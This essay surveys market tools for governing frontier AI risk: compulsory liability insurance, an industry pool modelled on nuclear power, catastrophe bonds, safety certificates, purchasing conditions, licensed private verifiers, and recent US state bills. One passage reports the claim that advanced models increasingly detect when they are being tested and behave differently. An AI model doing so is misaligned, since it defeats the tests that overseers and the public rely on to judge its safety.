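Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that governments should require frontier developers to carry liability insurance. Regulators would set the minimum coverage and check that insurers could pay claims, neither of which requires expert opinion about which models are safe. Insurers would judge safety from each model's training, its test results and how widely people use it. They would charge more when they could not tell how safe a model was, including when a lab withheld information.

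Weil relies on competition among insurers to keep premiums accurate, whereas Trout would prefer a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the labs own together. They are mostly thinking of different losses. An insurer that charges too little for chatbot errors soon loses money, but one that charges too little for a once-in-a-century disaster can win customers and report profits for decades. Competition could therefore drive down premiums for disasters, and a single insurer would be under less pressure to cut them. Trout would limit the insurance requirement to catastrophic risks and ban pure captives, which insure only their parent company.

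Weil admits that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer also can't lose more than its assets. He would make insurers disclose their assessments of those risks and hold them liable for false assessments.

American nuclear power offers a model for larger losses. Under a 1957 law, each operator buys private insurance, all operators contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, and the government provides a backstop. CSIS cites a July 2026 report by AIUC, several insurers and researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which outlines an AI version with about $500 million of private insurance and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. With a $20 billion pool, a $30 billion accident would cost the responsible lab or its insurer $0.5 billion, the labs together $20 billion, and taxpayers $9.5 billion. Each lab would then have a reason to care how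 its rivals behave. But the public would still pay nearly a third of the cost, and a larger share if the accident were bigger.

Trout (2024) proposed that the government charge developers for this protection in advance, through a fee on each large training run based mainly on the computing used. The fee would make development more expensive even if nobody bought the model. Computing is a crude measure of danger, however, and a lab that spent more on safeguards would not pay less unless officials adjusted the fee.

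### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could also take on some of the risk directly. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes the same for AI. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which keeps it in safe assets, and the lab pays them a yearly return, called a coupon. If a defined disaster happens, the investors lose their money, which the entity releases to pay for the damage. If none happens before the bond ends, the investors get their money back.

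The proposal assumes that investors expect to lose 2 percent of their money each year and demand four to six times that amount on top:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

If five labs each paid $10 million a year, the combined $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million in bonds. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. To reward safety, each lab's coupon would depend on an independent index of its practices.

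It is difficult to define what should trigger a bond's payout. The bond could pay after a court awards damages, which is accurate but might take years. It could pay as soon as something measurable happens, such as a model gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, but that event might do no harm, or a disaster might not meet the definition. Or it could pay when AI losses across the industry pass some total, which avoids arguments about who was to blame but spreads the cost of one lab's carelessness across all of them.

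Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes seldom affect the stock market, but an AI disaster probably would. Suppose an investor has $900 million in shares and $100 million in catastrophe bonds. If a hurricane wipes out the bonds, the investor loses $100 million. If an AI disaster wipes them out and shares also fall by 20 percent, the investor loses $280 million. The investor could bet against technology shares as protection, but would lose money on that bet whenever those shares rose. Either way, a lab issuing AI catastrophe bonds has to offer a higher coupon.

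Bonds of this size would put little pressure on a lab. A poor safety score that doubled a lab's coupon would cost it $10 million a year, while releasing a model a month earlier could earn far more. Labs would also pay five to seven times the expected loss, so a lab with billions in cash has little reason to take part unless a regulator requires it. AI Frontiers suggests that a lack of buyers would signal that the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might just as well stay away because they distrust the trigger or already own too many AI shares.

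### Certificates and disclosure

Insurers, investors and customers need a way to tell a careful lab from a careless one. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that AI has become one of Akerlof's markets for lemons, where buyers cannot judge quality, so firms cannot charge more for safety. They cite a survey of 56 people who work in venture capital. Nearly three quarters thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14 percent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

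Voluntary disclosure may not help, because a lab that publishes its model's weaknesses can give evidence to anyone who later sues it, which puts it at a disadvantage to rivals that disclose nothing. Papakonstantinou and colleagues therefore propose independent certificates based on how a system affects people in actual use, including whether it benefits them. They doubt that tests before release are enough, since advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

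American pilots can report near misses with less risk to themselves because the reporting database removes their names and they get some protection from punishment. CSIS recommends a similar system for AI, with compulsory reports for the most severe incidents. Schwarcz and Wolff, who are sceptical of insurance as a regulator, also want standard incident data, which would give insurers some of the loss figures they lack.

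Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, make the broadest case for such tools. They argue that insurance, auditing, purchasing standards and investors' checks can all turn AI risk into financial risk, provided that companies disclose comparable information. They describe how a cautious company values an AI project with the formula

RAV = E(X) − λ × σ(X),

where E(X) is the expected profit, σ(X) is how uncertain that profit is, and λ is how much the company dislikes uncertainty. Suppose a bank expects an AI system to earn $100 million, with an uncertainty of $60 million and a λ of 0.5. The system is worth $70 million to the bank. If an audit reduces the uncertainty to $40 million, the value rises to $80 million, so the bank would pay up to $10 million for the audit.

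If the system also did $30 million of harm to strangers who could not sue, neither value would change. Tomei and colleagues do not claim that market forces alone can protect society, and they acknowledge that expected profit leaves out harm to others unless somebody deliberately adds it. A better audit can therefore make a harmful project more attractive by making its profits more certain.

### Conditions of purchase

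Large customers can refuse to buy from a lab that lacks a certificate or insurance. CSIS gives an example from shipping, where the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil in 2012. Nearly all major oil ports turn away uninsured ships, so Iran's exports fell sharply.

AI companies already give business customers some protection. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to cover its customers' losses if they were sued for copyright infringement for using its AI tools. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, reports that OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises within months. Smaller sellers bought insurance to compete, and had to meet the insurers' conditions. AIUC now requires companies to pass regular outside tests before it insures their AI agents.

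The copyright promises protected the buyers. CSIS notes that these promises do not cover deaths, discrimination or cyberattacks. It also notes that even large companies accept poor liability terms because so few labs sell frontier models. Buyers would have to insist on protection for third parties, though they would gain little from it themselves.

A government could act on the public's behalf by buying AI only from labs that meet a safety standard, but one government may not buy enough to change what a lab does. Suppose the standard would cost a lab $100 million a year, and sales to one government earn it $60 million. The lab would rather lose the sales. If three such governments adopted the same rule, the lab would stand to lose $180 million and would meet the standard. Governments can also use their buying power to push for weaker safeguards, as the Pentagon did when it demanded fewer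 restrictions from Anthropic.

### Regulatory markets

Certificates and purchasing rules do not settle who decides what counts as safe. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes splitting this job between governments and private regulators. A government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent payments or a reasonably low number of accidents. It would license private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes, and require companies to buy services from one of them. The private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions.

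Hadfield and Clark want to solve two problems at once. Officials often lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and companies that write their own rules decide, without voters' approval, what risks other people face. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the companies buying the service.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* summarises a 2024 workshop where 33 experts discussed such a framework. They concluded that governments still needed clearer goals, more technical expertise, a licensing system and pilot projects.

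Weil's main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to grade their securities and could take their business to whichever agency was most generous. A verifier that depends on repeat business from a few labs would be under the same pressure to be lenient. The government could revoke the licences of lenient verifiers, but to recognise them it would need the expertise that the system was meant to make unnecessary.

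CSIS answers that nobody licensed the rating agencies in this way, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio prohibit verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check or working for them. These rules address personal conflicts of interest, but a verifier that fails a company could still lose it as a customer. A government could remove much of this conflict by assigning verifiers to companies, though verifiers would then have less need to compete. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed verifiers, paid for the CSIS paper.

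Private regulators are also hard to compare by their results when the disasters they are meant to prevent are rare. An official can count fraudulent payments to see which regulator does best. But one verifier's labs might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's a 1 in 100 chance. The first group would then have a 99 percent chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, and the second a 90 percent chance. Both verifiers would probably have perfect records, so the government would still have to judge their methods.

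### What legislators have adopted

By late summer 2026, states had enacted only small parts of these plans:

- Connecticut's Public Act 26-100, signed in June, lets the state approve up to five verifiers in a pilot that begins in July 2027. Companies can choose whether to take part. If they do, the verification counts as evidence in their favour in a lawsuit but does not fully protect them.
- Illinois passed a law in July that requires large frontier developers to have independent audits, the first of which the law firm Morrison Foerster dates to 2028. CSIS points out that the state does not license the auditors or give their findings any particular legal effect.
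- Virginia ordered a study of licensed verifiers.
- Ohio's House Bill 628 was still in committee in early August. It would make courts presume that a verified company was not liable, unless there was clear and convincing evidence of serious misconduct, such as lying to the verifier.
- California's SB 813, which would have given certified developers a shield from liability, failed.

The FRONTIER Act, which US House members introduced in July, would require the largest AI developers to hire licensed verifiers. It was still a proposal in August, when Fortune (2026) ran an opinion piece supporting it. Under an earlier draft, a federal body would have decided how much risk was acceptable, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. That draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on developing AI models. In the European Union, the Commission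 withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025.

The Ohio and California bills resemble a plan in Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which would protect labs that choose certification from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. Weil objects that this protection would encourage labs to do only what the certificate requires, rather than reduce risk in whatever way works. If a certified lab discovered a new danger that the standard does not mention, the protection would remove much of the reason liability gives it to spend money on that danger. Connecticut's approach keeps more of that incentive, because a victim can still win a lawsuit.

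Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* would make verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for other harms. This division is sensible because customers, insurers and courts give companies some reason to certify that a chatbot will not harm its users, but much less reason to certify that a model will not help strangers build a weapon.

### How much needs public authority

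In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman argue that markets can do less on their own than Tomei and colleagues suggest. Freedman runs Fathom, so he does not oppose private verification. They argue that only governments can decide who is liable, set minimum standards that bind every company, and grant or withdraw verifiers' licences. They also argue that without liability rules, insurers cannot price AI risk and purchasing rules cannot depend on compliance.

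Markets can do a good deal to price AI risk before legislators act. AIUC, for example, wrote its own standard and sells insurance to companies that meet it, and a hospital can require its AI suppliers to be certified to that standard without waiting for a new law. These arrangements still rely on courts to enforce contracts and on existing liability law.

Hadfield and Freedman are right about the harms that matter most here. A voluntary standard doesn't constrain a lab that ignores it, and that lab may win customers by releasing its models sooner. Outsiders who might be harmed cannot add protections for themselves to a contract between a lab and a hospital. Hardly anyone will volunteer to pay for losses from a disaster that would otherwise fall mainly on other people, so some public body has to require payment.

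### Who sets the price

The instruments differ in whose judgement of the risk a lab ends up paying for.

| Instrument | Who sets the price | Whose direction it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | Juries, guided by experts and limited by law | A few citizens chosen by lot, after an accident |
| Voluntary insurance | Insurers | Insurers and their shareholders, up to the policy limit |
| Compulsory insurance | Legislators choose the amount of cover, and insurers choose the rate | Voters and insurers |
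| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, and whoever runs the safety index | People with money to invest |
| Certificates and purchasing rules | Standard-setters, and buyers who refuse uncertified products | Large customers, or voters if the buyer is a government |
| Regulatory markets | Officials choose the outcomes, and verifiers decide who meets them | Voters, as far as officials can check the verifiers |

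Juries come closest to giving each person an equal say, because jurors' influence does not depend on their wealth. But 12 people deciding one case are a small and unpredictable sample of the public, and the only victims they hear from are those who can sue. Bond investors are furthest from giving people an equal say, though they have a reason to estimate the risk carefully. Their price reflects only the losses that would trigger the bond, and they would charge the same for two disasters that each used up the whole bond, even if one killed a thousand times as many people.

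When insurance is compulsory, legislators may influence its price more than insurers do, because they set the minimum cover. If a lab has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a $20 billion accident, expected claims are $3 million a year when the law requires $300 million of cover, and $200 million when it requires the full $20 billion. Insurers might disagree about whether the chance is 1 percent or 2 percent, which would double the premium, but raising the required cover from $300 million to $20 billion would multiply it by about 67, provided that anyone will sell that much cover.
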